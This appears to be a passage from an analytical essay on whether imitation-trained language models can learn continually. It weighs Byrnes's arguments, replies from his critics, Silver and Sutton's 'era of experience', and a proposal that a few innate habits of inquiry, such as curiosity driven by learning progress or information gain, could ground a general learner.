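Byrnes allows that imitation could work in principle. He contrasts the transformer with Solomonoff induction, an idealised prediction method that considers every computable algorithm, favours shorter ones and drops those that the data contradict. The Deep Q network is a computable algorithm, so this ideal imitator would eventually find it, including its learning rule, and could run it. But it would need an impossibly powerful computer. A transformer searches a far smaller space, limited to what it can compute in one forward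 pass, a single trip through the layers from input to output.

| | Ideal imitator | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| What it searches | all computable algorithms | all forward passes its architecture allows |
| What it ends up with, given unlimited data | the Deep Q network, which goes on learning | the forward pass that comes closest to the Deep Q network |

More data won't help the transformer if nothing it can represent is close enough to the learner it is copying. A programmer could try to extend the search to learning algorithms, but each candidate would need its own expensive training run. Byrnes says even ambitious searches of this kind have covered only about 100 bits, or a hundred yes-or-no choices, which is far less information than the source code of a learning algorithm contains.

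He accepts that a transformer can imitate a little learning. He cites von Oswald and colleagues' finding that attention layers can reproduce a few gradient steps, and he grants that future language models might match whatever a nation of human geniuses could do in one minute, since people can't build and absorb many new concepts in a minute either. But he thinks the geniuses would come out with new sciences and new schools of philosophy after a hundred years in a sealed building with a virtual world to explore, and that frozen language models would not.

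Byrnes also warns against several conclusions, including that language models are dumb and that they can't scale to superintelligence. He is inclined to think today's models get most of their ability from imitation, but he doesn't argue for that here. He leaves open whether some other setup could make a language model learn continually.

### The linear-algebra test

Byrnes proposes an experiment to show what he thinks a context window cannot do. Researchers would remove all linear algebra, and everything that derives from it, from the training text and train a language model on what is left. They would then put several linear algebra textbooks in its context window. His "strong prediction" is that the model could not answer tricky questions that the books don't answer, or take the subject further. Nobody has run the experiment.

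He thinks the difficulty is that the concepts depend on one another. An eigenvector of a matrix, for example, is a vector that keeps its direction, or exactly reverses it, when the matrix multiplies it. That definition is no use to a reader who doesn't know what a matrix is or how it multiplies a vector. Each layer of a transformer builds on the layer below, so the number of layers limits how many such steps it can take in one pass. A model that already has the concepts in its weights can skip many of these steps, but a model without them has to start again from the most basic concepts for every word it writes. A student with the same books might need weeks or months, but her brain changes as she studies, so she can eventually build on a sentence that baffled her at first.

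Byrnes thinks it wouldn't help to add the working notes of Arthur Cayley and Hermann Grassmann, two nineteenth-century founders of the subject. The notes would record how a learner's ideas changed, but the model's weights would still be fixed while it read them.

He offers three observations in support. AI companies spend billions of dollars a year on training data, which suggests that having a concept in the weights matters a great deal. Some people doing very original work report that models get confused and fall back on familiar ideas. Models also do worse when working on large private programs whose many interlocking parts appear nowhere on the internet. These observations fit his view, but they fit equally well with the milder view that models learn new concepts from context slowly and unreliably and are getting better at it. Results in mathematics don't settle the matter either, since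 a model can solve a very hard problem with concepts that mathematicians already have.

The experiment would also be hard to interpret. Physics, statistics, computer graphics and machine learning all use linear algebra, so a model trained without any of that material might fail because it was worse at technical thinking in general. A newly invented field, with its own textbook, would be a fairer test. *CL-bench* is a step toward such a test, though it measures the use of new knowledge rather than the ability to extend it.

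### Notes, stored activations and retraining

Byrnes's readers had good replies, several of them about the limit on serial steps, where each step needs the result of the one before. Within a forward pass, information only moves up through the layers, so what layer 7 works out at the twelfth word can't reach layer 4 at the seventy-second. But a model that reasons in text reads each word it writes back in at the bottom layer. Ten thousand words of reasoning therefore allow ten thousand passes through the layers, each of which can use what came before. A model might write itself a clear explanation of matrices, then use it to understand eigenvectors.

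Byrnes answered that the model's own notes are just more textbook material, which it reads "with fresh eyes" each time. If no explanation of eigenvectors could work in a single pass, one the model wrote itself won't work either. His critic replied that reinforcement learning could teach a model to write explanations suited to its own lower layers, try several, and notice when it hasn't understood. This would be messy and inefficient, as the human discovery of linear algebra was.

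I find it useful to put a number on this channel, even a rough one.

A word from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits. AlphaZero, the program that taught itself Go and chess, has something like 30 million weights, which change with every update. At 16 bits each, they come to 480 million bits, or about 29 million words. A learner doesn't need to write out its weights, and a good definition can convey a lot in one sentence, but only to a reader who already has the concepts it uses, which is Byrnes's point again. He goes too far when he says that 10,000 passes of written reasoning change nothing, because they remove the limit on the number of steps. But each step can still pass only a little information to the next.

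The critic also replied that a transformer's stored activations can do the job of updated weights. The model keeps the keys and values it has computed for earlier words and uses them, through attention, to process later ones. Once it has written a good account of matrices, the entry for the final full stop might hold a rich representation of the idea that the model can use later. Dherin and colleagues' result, that reading some context has the same effect as a small change of weights, makes this more plausible. However, an entry stored at layer 5 contains only four layers' worth of processing, and the richer entries higher up are available only to layers at least as high. The lower layers therefore still start nearly from scratch at each new word. The critic agreed that current models are bad at using stored activations this way and that ordinary pre-training might never produce the mechanisms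 needed.

One reader argued that Byrnes should have blamed the transformer rather than imitation. A transformer with D layers can carry out at most roughly D steps of gradient descent in a single pass, however its weights were trained. A recurrent network, which carries a state forward from each step to the next, has no such limit. Byrnes conceded that a state of a billion numbers could in principle stand in for a billion weights, but he has "a rather strong belief" that training would never find such an arrangement in practice, and that running it would take orders of magnitude more computation than running the original learner. He may well be right, but this is an intuition about what training can find, and such intuitions about neural networks have often been wrong. Some researchers claim that experiments in "algorithm distillation" show transformers imitating a learning process on a small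 scale, but Byrnes thinks the experiments don't show this.

The most practical reply was periodic retraining. A developer could collect what a model worked out during the week, turn it into training text and update the weights overnight. One critic, who also doubts that context alone is enough, now leans towards betting that slightly cleverer fine-tuning will work. Another pointed to Sakana AI's February 2026 work, in which a second network takes a document as input and directly produces a small set of changes to a language model's weights.

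Byrnes agrees that a loop of this kind would count as a continual learning algorithm, but he says its learning would come from the code that gathers data and updates the weights, so it doesn't contradict his claim about imitation. He also predicts that a closed group of language models training on their own output would not arrive at useful new concepts. When a reader cited a recent mathematical system as counterevidence, Byrnes replied that it relied on software that checks proofs, while people did mathematics for centuries without such software.

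There is a risk that no success could count against Byrnes's argument. A reader observed that ten years ago the same argument would have seemed to rule out a model doing eight hours of expert programming, which involves learning one's way around unfamiliar code. Byrnes replied that this isn't really learning, because someone who had read two billion lines of code, the equivalent of reading day and night for a century, could do such tasks by recombining what they knew. He may be right, but without an independent way to tell recombination from learning, he could say the same about the next achievement. The linear-algebra test is valuable because it commits him in advance to a result that would count against him.

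Byrnes's argument is strongest as a claim about what is practical for a frozen transformer that has to accumulate new concepts over a long period. It doesn't refute deep learning in general, because his own example of a real learner, the Deep Q network, is a neural network that learns by gradients. He therefore challenges the idea that prediction alone is enough, but not the idea that gradient training alone is enough. The innate part his argument requires is a learning rule. One critic suggested that imitation might pick out the right rule from a family written by programmers. Byrnes accepted this in principle, but somebody would still have to supply the family.

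### Learning from the world instead of from people

Both sides of this debate quote Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) describes a pattern that recurs across seventy years of AI research. Researchers build their own understanding of a problem into a program. This helps at first and is satisfying, but progress levels off, and a general method with far more computing power eventually overtakes the program. Massive search beat the world chess champion in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand chess. Search and self-play did the same in Go twenty years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract.

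People often cite Sutton's essay in favour of simply enlarging language models. In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, Benson-Tilsen objects that this doesn't follow, because somebody still has to invent the general methods that use the computing power. Sutton himself concludes that researchers should stop building in simple ideas about space, objects, multiple agents or symmetries, and build in "only the meta-methods that can find and capture this arbitrary complexity".

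That sentence comes close to the proposal for innate habits of inquiry. Three of the four things he would leave out resemble items on the usual list of core knowledge, and he wants agents that can discover things as people do. But the meta-methods he names are search and learning. He doesn't mention probing a surprise or designing an experiment, so counting him as a supporter of innate habits extends his view. His historical cases also had a clear measure of success, such as a won game or a correctly transcribed word. General methods need such a measure, and much of life doesn't provide one.

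Language models fit the lesson only partly. They use enormous computing power and very little hand-coded knowledge, but they learn from a record of human discoveries. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver, who led much of DeepMind's work on Go, and Richard Sutton argue that this record is running out as a source of progress. They expect imitation to produce competence at many human tasks, but not superhuman ability in areas such as mathematics and science, because new theorems and technologies aren't in the data yet.

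They ask how a model trained on the human thought of earlier times would have explained a physical problem. Five thousand years ago it might have appealed to spirits, and a thousand years ago to God. People got past each way of thinking by forming hypotheses, running experiments and revising their principles. A system that never tests its inherited assumptions against the world would, they say, become an "echo chamber" of existing knowledge. This is a good argument against learning from text alone, but it is weaker against a model that has read about the experimental method and can run experiments, because that model has also inherited a way to correct its assumptions.

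Silver and Sutton want four changes. Agents should have long streams of experience instead of short conversations, and should act on the world through more than dialogue. They should plan with a model of what their actions will cause, and not only in human terms. Their rewards should come from the consequences of their actions. If an expert rates cake recipes only by reading them, the agent can never discover a good cake that the expert underrates. It can discover one if people eat the cake and report whether they liked it.

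Silver and Sutton's best example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that proves theorems in a formal language. It started with about a hundred thousand human proofs, then generated a hundred million more from its own experience, by trial and error, with software checking each one. Silver and Sutton also claimed that progress from human data alone was "demonstrably slowing", but they gave no measurement. The claim remains untested because the leading models have also been trained with reinforcement learning.

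They think today's technology, with well-chosen algorithms, is already a strong enough foundation, so they are not arguing against deep learning. They also count adaptation in context as learning from experience, whereas Byrnes insists that the weights must change. They sympathise with the idea that intelligence could emerge from maximising even a single reward, because a simple goal in a complex world may take many skills to achieve. On that view, an agent would learn habits of inquiry, such as experimenting, because they increase its reward.

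Silver and Sutton suggest that a network could turn a user's goal into a reward by combining signals from the world, but *Experience Is More Than Reward* points out that they don't explain how it would choose those signals. A fitness assistant, for example, might find that a user's resting heart rate is improving while their sleep gets worse. It would have to decide which signal matters more and whether to revise what it concluded last month. Reward alone can't settle this, because the assistant is still deciding what the reward should be. A built-in habit of checking one signal against another might help, or the assistant might have to learn that habit.

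Dwarkesh Patel gives a more direct reply in *thoughts on sutton*. He says models could not have reached their recent results by reinforcement learning from scratch, because they needed human data to get started. For example, suppose a proof takes fifty steps, with ten options at each. A learner that chooses at random will find a given proof about once in 10^50 attempts. If imitation has taught it to choose correctly nine times out of ten, it will succeed about once in 194 attempts, which is often enough for reinforcement to start. Patel compares Sutton's objection to telling someone pasteurising milk to stop heating it because people will drink it cold. On the Dwarkesh Podcast he adds that imitation and reinforcement learning are continuous, and that some future form of fine-tuning during use might replicate continual learning.

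Patel is surely right that copying can be a useful stage, but it may not be a necessary one. Silver has founded a company, Ineffable Intelligence, on the bet that it isn't. According to Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, the company uses reinforcement learning with no pre-training and no human data. Sequoia is an investor, so its confidence is not evidence that the approach will work. AlphaZero succeeded without learning from human games, but only in games with fixed rules and a final score. Success in a less structured setting would show that a learner can do without imitation, but not that learners that begin with imitation must fail.

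### Gaining a concept without copying it

In *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation* (2023), the psychologist Alison Gopnik, with Eunice Yiu and Eliza Kosoy, argues that language models are best seen as a cultural technology. Like writing, print or libraries, they give people access to what others already know. Finding out something new takes a different process, in which a learner seeks the truth by acting on the world and comparing what happens with what it expected.

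In one of their puzzles, the task was to draw a circle without a compass. A ruler is the object most closely associated with a compass, but a round-bottomed teapot is more useful because it can be traced. Children and adults mostly picked the teapot, and the language models of the time did so less often. Those models are now old, and newer ones train on text that includes the puzzle, so a good score today would prove little. The distinction between transmission and truth-seeking is still useful, but it applies most clearly to a model that has only learned to predict text. A model that writes a program, runs it and learns from the failure has obtained some evidence that no person passed on to it.

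In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a debate with the researcher Abram Demski, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen applies the distinction to single concepts. He separates gaining an idea "originarily", by coming to it oneself, from copying it. The idea needn't be new to the world. He says children mostly work out for themselves what a chair is and only then attach the word "chair" to it, whereas a language model gets the concept from human usage. He sees the question of whether AGI is near as a question about this ability to gain ideas independently.

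Benson-Tilsen distrusts fluent answers from language models because he thinks the models' concepts are partial and don't adapt to fit new situations. When a person talks sensibly about category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics, one can usually infer that they have a feel for the objects involved. They could recognise the same structure somewhere unexpected, or say what would change if it lost one of its properties. He thinks the same inference fails for language models. He also argues that continual training would not fix this if it resembled present training. The model would gain more partial concepts, each from a great deal of data, but would still be poor at quickly reworking ideas as people do. Byrnes wants the weights to keep changing, but Benson-Tilsen thinks that could leave the main problem unsolved.

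Demski accepts much of the diagnosis. He has found that models explain textbook category theory well but make basic mistakes when he asks for something slightly different, although he had not tried this with reasoning models. But he doubts that the limits are fundamental. In one experiment, models trained only on the inputs and outputs of an unnamed function could sometimes write out the function's code, so they had inferred something nobody had told them. In the BabyLM Challenge, researchers adjusted the architecture of transformers and repeated the data to reach roughly the level of GPT-2 with about as much language as a person encounters. Demski also notes that developers have already moved beyond pure imitation, which is limited by what people can write, first to training on human ratings, which is limited by what people can judge, and then to training on checkable answers, which has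 neither limit.

These examples count against the claim that networks can only repeat what they have read. They are weaker evidence that networks can form new concepts, because inferring a short function from its outputs, in a programming language the model already knows, falls far short of inventing the idea of a function. But Benson-Tilsen offers no evidence in the debate for his own claim that children learn originarily.

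He thinks a strong mind depends on many algorithmic ideas, which evolution found through an immense search, and that people have so far found few of them. If he is right, a learner needs more than copying, and a few built-in habits may not be enough either.

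## The case for a small set of innate meta-behaviours

Supporters of innate meta-behaviours agree with Byrnes and Benson-Tilsen that copying does not produce a learner, but they think only a handful of habits are missing, and that a learner with those habits could work out the rest. No single author makes the whole argument, and those who make parts of it do so for other purposes.

Jean-Louis Dessalles, a researcher at Telecom Paris, comes closest to making this case. In *From Reflex to Reflection* (2019), he explores the idea that intelligence results from "a limited repertoire of mechanisms" and recommends adding two of them to neural networks. The abstract of his talk that same month at LIG (2019), a computing laboratory in Grenoble, attributes the main differences between human and artificial intelligence to "a small set of cognitive operations". But Dessalles wants programmers to put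 these operations on top of trained networks, and he does not claim that a learner could start with them and arrive at a theory of knowledge.

### The argument in four premises

Assembled from its parts, the argument goes like this:

1. Human text records the products of inquiry more than the process.
2. A learner needs some way to select, test and revise ideas before it can profit from culture.
3. No learner can learn every one of its own learning rules, so some must be innate.
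4. The innate set must be small.

The conclusion is that a general learner must start with a few innate habits for selecting, testing and revising ideas.

Dessalles holds something like premise 1 when he says that statistical techniques "rely exclusively on pre-digested expertise". Gopnik is the closest source for premise 2. People who study learning algorithms generally accept premise 3. The usual support for premise 4 is a calculation about the genome by the neuroscientist Anthony Zador, who draws a rather different lesson from it. The wording and order of the premises, and the conclusion, are a reconstruction.

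### What text leaves out

A published proof gives the steps that worked, usually not in the order they were found. A paper on a new drug seldom mentions the compounds that the laboratory dropped early. A network trained to predict such texts therefore gets much more practice at stating results than at deciding what to try next.

Some of the process of inquiry is never written down. *Computational Theories of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Oudeyer, 2018) describes a baby of eight or nine months who wants a box of sweets from the top of a kitchen cupboard. The baby can watch adults stand up and climb, but he can't see which muscles they tense or what they are attending to. Similarly, a scientist's notebook shows what she measured, but rarely what led her to measure it.

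Still, people write down more of the process than the premise suggests. Programmers post their failed attempts, with the error messages and the reasoning that led to a fix. Referees explain why an experiment doesn't support its conclusion, and whole textbooks teach experimental design. If only a thousandth of a training set of 10 trillion words were like this, it would still amount to 10 billion words, which would take a person about 76 years to read at 250 words a minute without sleep. The premise is right that the process makes up a small share of text, but nobody has shown that it is too scarce for a network to learn. Byrnes's objection that a record of someone learning doesn't provide the ability to learn is separate, because it doesn't depend on how much of the process is recorded.

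### Testing before trusting

The second premise is that a learner must be able to test ideas before it can benefit from culture. In *A Separate Kind of Intelligence* (2019), Gopnik points out that cultural learning would be pointless if each generation only imitated the last one exactly. Somebody has to produce something new enough to be worth copying. This is a good reason to think that a culture needs inquirers, but it doesn't show that each individual must be one before starting to copy, since a child might well copy first and inquire later.

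Language models are an awkward case for the premise. They start with random weights and no habit of checking anything, yet they have profited more from human culture than any other machine. They do revise, because every wrong prediction changes the weights, but they test their predictions only against more text. A defender can reply that the developers did the selecting when they removed spam and duplicates before training. That is true, but it weakens the premise to the claim that someone has to select, not necessarily the learner. The psychologist Cecilia Heyes would object for a different reason, since she thinks people get many of their habits of thinking from culture.

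Even so, a learner that cannot test ideas against the world cannot correct the mistakes it inherits. Silver and Sutton's history of spirits and gods supports this weaker premise, but it concerns going beyond culture and does not cover what must come first.

### The regress

Suppose a robot has learned how to learn from its mistakes. It must have used some earlier method to do so. If it learned that method too, it must have used a still earlier one. Since the robot has not existed forever, the series begins with a method it did not learn. As Dessalles puts it, "All learning systems are biased, and therefore part of them is innate".

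In *A critique of pure learning* (2019), Zador cites the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that no learning algorithm is good at everything. For example, suppose someone labels three objects 0 or 1 and shows the learner two of the labels. If every possible labelling is equally likely, the third label is 0 in half of the labellings that match those two, so no learning method can predict it better than a coin toss. A learner can do better only if it expects some labellings more than others, and the first such expectations can't have come from experience.

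The regress argument is sound, but it proves very little. Programmers write gradient descent, so networks don't have to learn it, and together with an architecture and some random weights it ends the regress. Byrnes's account of the brain ends it in much the same way. In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, he suggests that large parts of the brain first produce random garbage and gradually become useful through a learning algorithm that runs during the animal's life. On that account something is certainly innate, but it needn't resemble inquiry.

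*AI-GAs* (2019), short for "AI-generating algorithms", takes this further. It observes that learned solutions have repeatedly replaced hand-designed ones in machine learning. It therefore proposes that researchers stop designing the pieces of an intelligent machine and let an outer process learn them, including the architecture and the learning algorithm. The regress still has to stop somewhere, but it could stop at a process with no built-in curiosity, such as the mutation and selection that produced curious animals.

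The conclusion also doesn't follow from the premises. Even if a learner must be able to test ideas before it is exposed to culture, it might acquire that ability by trial and error from a simpler rule. This happened on a small scale in the slot machine example, where gradient training gave the network a policy of trying both machines. The argument therefore needs a fifth premise, that habits of inquiry are too hard to learn from anything simpler in the time available. Reasoning about regresses can't establish this premise, because it is a claim about what training can do.

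### How much a genome can hold

One reason to keep the starting set small is generality. The robot with a built-in rule about hidden objects could not cope with a game that broke the rule, and a longer list of such rules would fail in more worlds. The other reason is the limited size of the human genome, which people who see the brain as a general learner also cite.

The genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs. Each is one of four kinds and so carries 2 bits, which makes 6.2 billion bits, or 775 megabytes. Zador compares the genome's capacity with what a wiring diagram of the brain would require. With about 10^11 neurons, it takes log₂(10^11), or about 37 bits, to name the neuron at the far end of one connection. For all 10^14 connections, or synapses, that comes to

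10^14 × 37 = 3.7 × 10^15 bits.

Specifying every connection in the human brain would take about 600,000 times as much information as the genome can hold, even if every base pair were used for wiring. Zador calls this limit the genomic bottleneck. Genes must therefore encode rules for growing the connections.

Very specific behaviours can also fit through the genomic bottleneck, so the bottleneck alone doesn't show that what is innate is a few general habits. Zador himself thinks that most animal behaviour is innate and much of it very specific. Spiders are born ready to hunt. Related species of deer mice dig burrows of different lengths and shapes, and a mouse raised by a foster mother of the other species still digs the kind of burrow its biological parents dig.

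Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, showed how a small genome might encode innate ability. They took a network with about 600,000 weights that classifies handwritten digits, and gave it a "genome" in the form of a second network with only about 2,000. Each unit in the large network had a binary label, and the small network took the labels of two units and output the strength of the connection between them. They trained the two networks in alternation, so that the large one settled on a solution the small one could encode. They then built a new large network from the small one's output. Before any training, it classified 94% of new digits correctly, compared with 98% for a network trained in the ordinary way. With a genome about a thousand times smaller than the large network, accuracy before training was still 79%.

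A small code can evidently hold particular skills, such as reading digits, but it did less to help networks learn. On a harder task with colour photographs, the network with an innate head start began well ahead but then improved no faster than a random network that had reached the same level. The digit-reading network was slightly slower than a random one at learning to recognise clothes, as though it first had to forget the digits. The compressed version gave an advantage over ordinary transfer only when Shuvaev and colleagues transferred just the early layers of the photograph network to the task of reading house numbers.

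The human genome's 775 megabytes could hold many innate rules. If only a hundredth of the genome concerned the brain and each rule took up a kilobyte, there would be space for more than 7,000. The genome is too small to list every synapse, but its size is compatible with six innate habits, six thousand, or six habits plus inborn ideas of objects, faces and number. Genome size isn't a firm limit either, since the marbled lungfish's genome is more than 40 times as large as ours.

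Part of Zador's argument supports the case for general habits. He suggests that the bottleneck may favour generic rules for wiring the brain and changing that wiring, which would generalise better, and he notes how similar the visual and auditory parts of the cortex are. His best example is the rat's sense of place. When pups first explore outside the nest, cells in the hippocampus start to respond to particular spots, forming a map. Rats are born with the tendency to make maps but learn each map from experience. A habit of inquiry could likewise be innate, while the knowledge it produces is learned.

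According to *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*, a general learner's initial expectations about the world should take up extremely few bits compared with what it goes on to learn. A learner with thousands of innate rules could easily meet that standard, but the argument for meta-behaviours requires that the habits be few and that each be general.

Dessalles's test for generality is to scramble the learner's world systematically and see whether it still learns. If someone rearranges the pixels of every photograph in the same way, a plain network with no built-in idea of neighbouring pixels learns to recognise faces exactly as well as before. A convolutional network does worse, because its pattern detectors rely on which pixels are next to each other. Dessalles thinks children would have trouble with a language in which the second and third words of every sentence changed places. A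 habit of looking again at whatever one failed to predict should pass this test, but a habit of looking at faces should fail it. However, by the no-free-lunch theorem, a learner that expects nothing in particular will be slow wherever a better-prepared one is quick.

### The candidates

Nobody has proposed exactly the following list, but each item on it has a source:

- Attending to surprise. The learner returns to what it failed to predict. Dessalles and Oudeyer both build on this, and both replace raw surprise with something more selective.
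- Intervening. The learner acts in order to see what happens. Gopnik remarks that children will spend energy "in order to turn out to be wrong", which adults seldom do.
- Seeking explanations. The learner looks for a shorter account of what it has observed. Dessalles's example is the series 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 4, 4, 4, 4, which most people describe as "n repeated n times".
- Noticing contradiction. Someone who sees a house without a door wonders how people get in.
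- Weighing informants. Oudeyer cites evidence that infants turn for help to the people they expect to be informative.
- Replaying experience. A robot in Oudeyer's review tries to move its hand to the right, moves it left by mistake and knocks a joystick. It goes back over the attempt and learns from it how to move left and how to move the joystick.

Some of these meta-behaviours may be the same habit under two names. For instance, a contradiction between a belief and an observation is a kind of surprise. Deep learning already has a version of at least one of them, since the Deep Q network trained on stored samples of its past moves.

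Gopnik adds an account of timing, comparing childhood to simulated annealing, a search method that makes large random jumps at first and smaller ones later to avoid settling too early on a poor solution. On this view, a four-year-old's noise and impulsiveness help the child collect data, even though they make it harder to get anything done. She also reports that species with long childhoods tend to be the ones that depend on learning, including among birds, marsupials and butterflies. But if adults have largely lost the habit of seeking out error, it is odd that they do nearly all the science. Perhaps scientists have kept the habit, or perhaps their training and institutions make up for its loss. The second possibility would fit Heyes's view better than the view that the habits are innate.

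Dessalles's examples are also out of date. In 2019 he wrote that continuing a series like the one above was "way beyond what AI programs can solve" unless they could look up the answer, and that neural networks could not detect inconsistencies. Language models now do both, at least in ordinary cases, and nobody added his mechanisms to them. They may have learned something equivalent, or they may have seen enough examples not to need it. Either way, he was wrong that a network would need those mechanisms built in to produce the behaviour.

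### The mathematics of curiosity

Oudeyer explains why the obvious way to make a machine curious, rewarding it for surprise as measured by its prediction error, goes wrong in an open world. Many things are surprising but unlearnable, either because they are random or because their causes are hidden. A robot rewarded for prediction errors could watch television static indefinitely.

Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of neural networks, was an early advocate of a better reward, in 1991. Oudeyer and his colleague Frédéric Kaplan later developed a similar idea independently, as a hypothesis about how living things learn. The learner earns a reward for getting better at predicting:

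learning progress = average error a while ago − average error now.

Here is how three activities might compare:

| Activity | Error a while ago | Error now | Learning progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watching static | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Flicking a familiar switch | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Pushing a joystick | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.30 |

A learner rewarded for surprise would choose the static, where the error is largest. One rewarded for progress would choose the joystick until its error there levelled off, then move on to something else. It should therefore progress from easier things to harder ones without a teacher to order them.

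In one experiment that Oudeyer reviews, a humanoid robot sat among several objects. Its hand could push a joystick that moved a toy crane, and the crane could push a ball that was out of reach. Another robot nearby moved on its own, and the humanoid could not control it. The engineers wanted the humanoid to move the ball, but rewarding it only for that would have been hopeless, because nearly every random sequence of arm movements misses even the joystick and so earns no reward. Instead, they let it set its own goals and spend its time on those where it was making the most progress. It played with its hand first and bumped into the joystick. Practising with the joystick led it to move the crane and then the ball, all within a few hours.

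An earlier four-legged robot with a similar reward explored the toys on a play mat and discovered that a second robot would imitate its sounds. Curiosity led it to another agent even though it had no special interest in company. This is the closest these experiments come to a learner entering a culture on its own.

The reward in these experiments fits on one line, but the learners started with more than a reward. The humanoid could already perceive each object's position and movement separately, and it was given the kinds of goal it might set. The four-legged robot began with a repertoire of movements and with detectors for motion, touch and pitch. The experiments show that one general habit can organise a lot of learning, but not that it can do so without other built-in abilities.

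Dessalles replaces surprise with what he calls complexity drop, the difference between the length of description one expected to need and the length that suffices. Specifying a draw of six numbers out of 49 takes about 24 bits, because there are about 14 million possible draws. If the draw is 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, a few bits are enough. Every draw is equally probable, so a learner that tracked only probabilities would see nothing odd in this one, whereas people would find it remarkable. In September 2009 the Bulgarian lottery produced the same six numbers in two consecutive draws. The second draw can be described very briefly as "the same as last time", and that description gives an inquirer a place to start looking.

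Learning progress looks backwards, at where practice has already paid off. Expected information gain looks forward, at what an experiment would teach. It begins with a measure of uncertainty. If a learner gives its hypotheses the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, its uncertainty in bits is

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …).

The expected information gain of an experiment is H before the experiment minus the average H after it, weighting each possible result by its probability.

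Suppose a toy has two levers, and it lights up whenever someone presses a lever that works. Either only A works, or only B works, or both do, and each possibility has a probability of 1/3. H is then log₂ 3, or 1.585 bits. If the learner presses both levers, the toy will light up in all three cases, so the probabilities stay where they were and the gain is 0 bits. If it presses A alone, there are two possible results:

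- The toy lights up, with probability 2/3. Only "A works" and "both work" remain, equally likely, so H is 1 bit.
- The toy stays dark, with probability 1/3. Only B works, so H is 0.

The average uncertainty afterwards is 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 0 = 0.667, and the gain is 1.585 − 0.667 = 0.918 bits.

The same measure gives the learner no reason to watch the television's static if all of its hypotheses assign the same probability to a black speck. The learner has a full bit of uncertainty about whether the next speck will be black or white, but seeing it leaves the probabilities of the hypotheses unchanged, so the gain is zero. The measure also works when the levers are unreliable. If a working lever lights the toy only 80% of the time, independently of the other, pressing A alone still has an expected gain of 0.52 bits, compared with 0.04 for pressing both.

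The formula can fail when the list of hypotheses omits the true one. Suppose the toy lights up only when both levers are down together, which was not on the list. The learner presses A and sees no light. It is now certain that only B works, and it calculates that further experiments have no value. If it presses B anyway, it finds that all three of its hypotheses are false, and the formula provides no way to decide what to think next. If the fourth possibility had been on the list from the start, with a probability of one quarter, pressing A and then B would have settled the matter.

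Oudeyer objects that theories that treat the brain as an ideal reasoner about probabilities need the full range of hypotheses in advance, and that the computation soon becomes unmanageable. A baby who wants sweets can't put a probability on pushing a chair to the cupboard and climbing it, because he sees the chair as an obstacle and has no notion of a tool. Measuring learning progress requires only a record of past errors. A learner can use this measure to decide that levers are worth more of its time, but not to choose which lever to press.

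### From habits to knowledge, experiment and analysis

A child could develop a theory of knowledge by learning which informants to trust. Suppose she wants to know which of two cups hides a sweet. Ann has been right nine times out of ten and Ben five times out of ten. If nothing else favours either cup and Ann points to the left one, the child can be about 90% sure the sweet is there, while Ben's pointing gives her no information. She can track the accuracy of her own memory, hunches and eyesight at dusk in the same way, and come to rely on whatever has proved accurate. This is a crude form of reliabilism, the view that a true belief is knowledge if a reliable process produced it. The method is circular, since she has to trust her eyes to find out that Ann was right, but professional epistemologists face the same problem, so it isn't a fair objection to the child's theory in particular.

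The route to experiment is the best worked out. Schoolteachers tell pupils to change one thing at a time, and a learner that seeks information would do this with the levers unprompted, because pressing both would teach it nothing. The rule follows from seeking information and calculating how much each action would reveal. The same calculation would also find exceptions to the rule, such as a toy that lights only when two levers are pressed together.

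Dessalles proposes a mechanism for analytic thought that he calls contrast. Say a network describes a face by many features and measures how far each is from typical, in standard deviations. One face is off by 0.3 on each of a hundred features. Another is typical except for a missing eyebrow, which puts it off by 3 on a single feature. The squared differences add up to 9 in both cases, so the two faces are equally far from typical overall. Contrast subtracts the typical face from each and discards all the small differences. This leaves nothing for the first face, but for the second it leaves a missing eyebrow, as an image that the network can recognise like any other.

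Dessalles hopes to get from contrast to negation and explanation. If a learner contrasts an animal with a typical cat, the remaining difference may be size, which gives "this is not a cat, because it is too big". Contrasting pairs of numbers might produce the relations "smaller" and "larger", and by contrasting those two relations, the learner might notice that they are opposites.

This last route contains the weakest step in the proposal. Once contrast has brought out the missing door, Dessalles writes that "some logical or causal reasoning device may then take over". But the habits were supposed to produce that device. Concluding that nobody could get into a house takes more than noticing that it has no door, and a proof takes more still, because it has to hold in cases that nobody has looked at. Dessalles said in 2019 that his mechanisms existed mostly on paper.

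History is another reason for doubt. If the habits are part of human nature, people had them for a very long time before anyone wrote down a system of logic or ran a controlled trial. A defender can say, with some justification, that formal logic only tidies up reasoning that everybody does anyway. But on the evidence of our species, the habits do not lead to analytic method within one lifetime. Developing it took many people who could build on each other's work.

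### Where the guesses come from

The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce recognised that testing requires a hypothesis to test, and he called the step of forming one to explain a puzzling fact "abduction". Around 1900 he argued that any such fact has more possible explanations than anyone could count, yet a physicist finds roughly the right one after perhaps a dozen guesses. Chance cannot explain this, because even with only a million candidates, a dozen random guesses would succeed about once in 83,000 tries. Peirce concluded that people have an instinct for guessing, which he compared to a chick's instinct for pecking at the right things. He thought this instinct was wrong more often than not, but right far more often than chance would allow.

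Peirce also understood how to test guesses efficiently, and his model was the game of twenty questions. Twenty well-chosen yes-or-no questions can distinguish 2^20, or about a million, possibilities, a gain of one bit per question in later terminology. His account therefore includes both a habit of testing guesses and an instinct for producing them. But the instinct is a problem for anyone who wants only habits to be innate. If evolution tuned it to the way nature works, it is a set of expectations about which theories are likely, which in Marcus's notation looks more like innate knowledge than an algorithm.

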